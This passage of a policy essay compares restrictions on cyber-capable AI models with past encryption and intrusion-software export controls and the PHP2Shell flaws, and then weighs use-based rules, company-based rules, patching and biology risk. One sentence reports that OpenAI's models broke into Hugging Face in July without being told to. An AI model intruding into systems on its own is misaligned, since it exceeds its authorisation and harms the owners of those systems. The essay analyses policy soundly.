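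Many Americans also ended up with the version that had weak, export-grade encryption, because it was easier to download. The government largely lifted the export limits in 2000, yet in 2015 researchers found that an eavesdropper could still trick many websites into using the old encryption.

The comparison with encryption controls fits filtered models fairly well. Fable 5's users get a weaker model for some defensive work because of a rule meant for attackers, just as shoppers in 1996 got weaker encryption because of a rule meant for foreign governments. The comparison fits less well in two respects. Weak encryption added a vulnerability to every product that used it, whereas restricting a model leaves existing vulnerabilities unfound. Also, a foreign programmer could learn encryption from a textbook, so the controls kept very little from a capable adversary. Nobody can rebuild Mythos that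 way, although GLM-5.3 shows that a well-funded competitor can produce something similar within months.

Access to a model on its developer's servers is also easier to restore. Anthropic restored its customers' access to Fable 5 in a day, while operators had to replace the weak encryption website by website. But any flaws that defenders failed to find during the shutdown remained in the software, and the stricter filter that Anthropic added to end the shutdown stayed in place.

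### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, is an agreement among about forty countries to coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on systems that build and deliver "intrusion software" and on the technology for developing such software, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

The original wording was much too broad. A researcher in Boston who found a flaw and emailed a German software company an explanation of how to exploit it might have needed a licence, because the email would have sent technology for developing intrusion software across a border. An incident-response team sharing details of an ongoing attack with colleagues abroad might have needed one too. Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the controls, says they threatened "catastrophic delays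 for defenders". The members added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017, four years after adopting the original text.

A limit on a hosted model would cause a somewhat different problem. The researcher in Boston could still email the German company, because the email doesn't contain the controlled model, but the company could not use the model to check the report or write the patch. The June order had this effect. It also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, so in that way it went further than the Wassenaar rules.

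Exemptions are harder to apply to a model than to an email. The exemptions for disclosure and incident response depend on purpose, which a government can verify afterwards from contracts and correspondence. A classifier has to infer the purpose within moments, usually from the text alone. Vetted access is the nearest equivalent to the Wassenaar exemptions, and a company can adjust it in days, without the agreement of forty governments. In both cases, officials wrote a rule quickly, with attackers in mind, and found out afterwards how defenders work. The signatories of the June letter wanted an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks, which could have uncovered the problem earlier.

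### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October, defenders had to race attackers in public over two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that about 70% of websites use. Security researchers had found the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, using OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the flaws could let an attacker without an account take control of a server. AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes.

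PHP's maintainers published emergency patches on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and many site operators worried that attackers with AI would turn the details into an attack before everyone could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. Popular AI notes that such shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

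Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI called PHP2Shell one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said frontier AI had found it before attackers did. If that is true, the case supports giving defenders strong models early. GLM-5.3 had been free to download for more than seven weeks by then, and an attacker could have used it to search the same code. However, OpenAI has a product to promote, and an attacker who had already found the flaws would have had reason to keep them secret.

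A small team of the maintainers had known of the bug for two years, according to Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The delay came from the difficulty of getting someone to recognise how serious the bug was and repair it. It was not caused by any limit on AI models, and a better model would not necessarily have ended it.

Accounts of the damage differ. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers but that nobody had seen mass exploitation. By 4 November, the headline above Ferreira's article said the exploit "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted to what some called "Black October". Even if there was little damage, that could mean either that the danger was small or that the rush to patch worked.

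### Three alternatives to restricting capability

A government could punish harmful uses instead of restricting models. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, whatever tool the intruder uses. This approach covers both open-weight and closed models, does not limit what honest users can do, and does not require anyone to define a dangerous level of capability. The government could strengthen it by requiring hosting companies to keep records that help investigators trace an attack.

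Use-based rules deter only people who expect to be punished. A ransomware gang protected by its own government can ignore an American prosecutor, and a prison sentence doesn't restore a hospital's records. These rules also work poorly when no person intends the harm. Nobody told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face in July, so there was no criminal user to charge.

Entity-based regulation applies to companies instead of models. A legislature might cover every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, and require each one to protect its weights, test its models, control internal use and report accidents. Each company would know in advance that the rules applied, without arguing over whether its latest model had passed 50% on some test. Inspectors could also examine models that the company never releases, such as the one behind most of the July incident.

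Such a law would miss a capable model from a small or foreign company. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the revenue at which California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties. A spending threshold might work better, but an American law would still be hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing. Such a law would also do nothing about a customer who misuses a compliant company's model, unless it required the company to limit access, which would bring back capability-based restriction.

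Moussouris would focus on fixing software. "The models' capabilities are not what make them dangerous. The bugs are," she wrote after Fable 5 returned. Once a flaw is fixed and users have installed the patch, no attacker can exploit it, even with a stolen or open-weight model. This approach doesn't require guessing users' intentions or keeping a secret for five months, and it is the only alternative that becomes more valuable as open models improve. Governments could pay maintainers, fund testing and require companies to update neglected systems.

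Patching is limited by how quickly maintainers can fix flaws. *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox* (Sandle, 2026) argues that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. PHP's maintainers knew about their bug for two years, which suggests that money for scanning would not be enough. Some equipment rarely gets patched at all. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap attack tools to do the most damage to industrial systems and connected devices, such as old security cameras and building controls, because their owners often don't know what they have. Patches also don't help when an attacker uses a stolen password or talks an employee into making a payment.

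Faster repair and restriction work better together than either does alone. Restriction delays attackers' access to tools, which gives defenders more time to fix bugs, but the delay is wasted if they don't fix them. Moussouris's point is therefore a good argument about where to spend money, but a weaker one against every limit on access, since the bugs will take years to fix and some of the people looking for them are criminals.

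### Why biology is different

If a model finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can fix it and send the repair to everyone within weeks. There is no comparably quick fix for a virus that a model has helped to evade human immunity. The closest equivalent is a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised in 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was extraordinarily fast, and producing and giving billions of doses took much longer.

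A lag of five months is less useful in biology, because defenders cannot close most of the weaknesses in that time. A limit would have to last for years to help much. The potential harm is also greater, since a contagious disease can spread far beyond the attacker's target. But fewer people need the most dangerous help. Millions of programmers have to repair code, while few scientists have a good reason to make a virus more transmissible, so it is easier to give those scientists vetted access and refuse everyone else.

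How much a model adds to the risk is less clear for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because an attacker with a written recipe still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas a working exploit is already a weapon. Those needs slow the attacker down and give governments other places to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check the sequences customers order.

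Open-weight models could still weaken a limit on AI help with biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear how useful they would have been.
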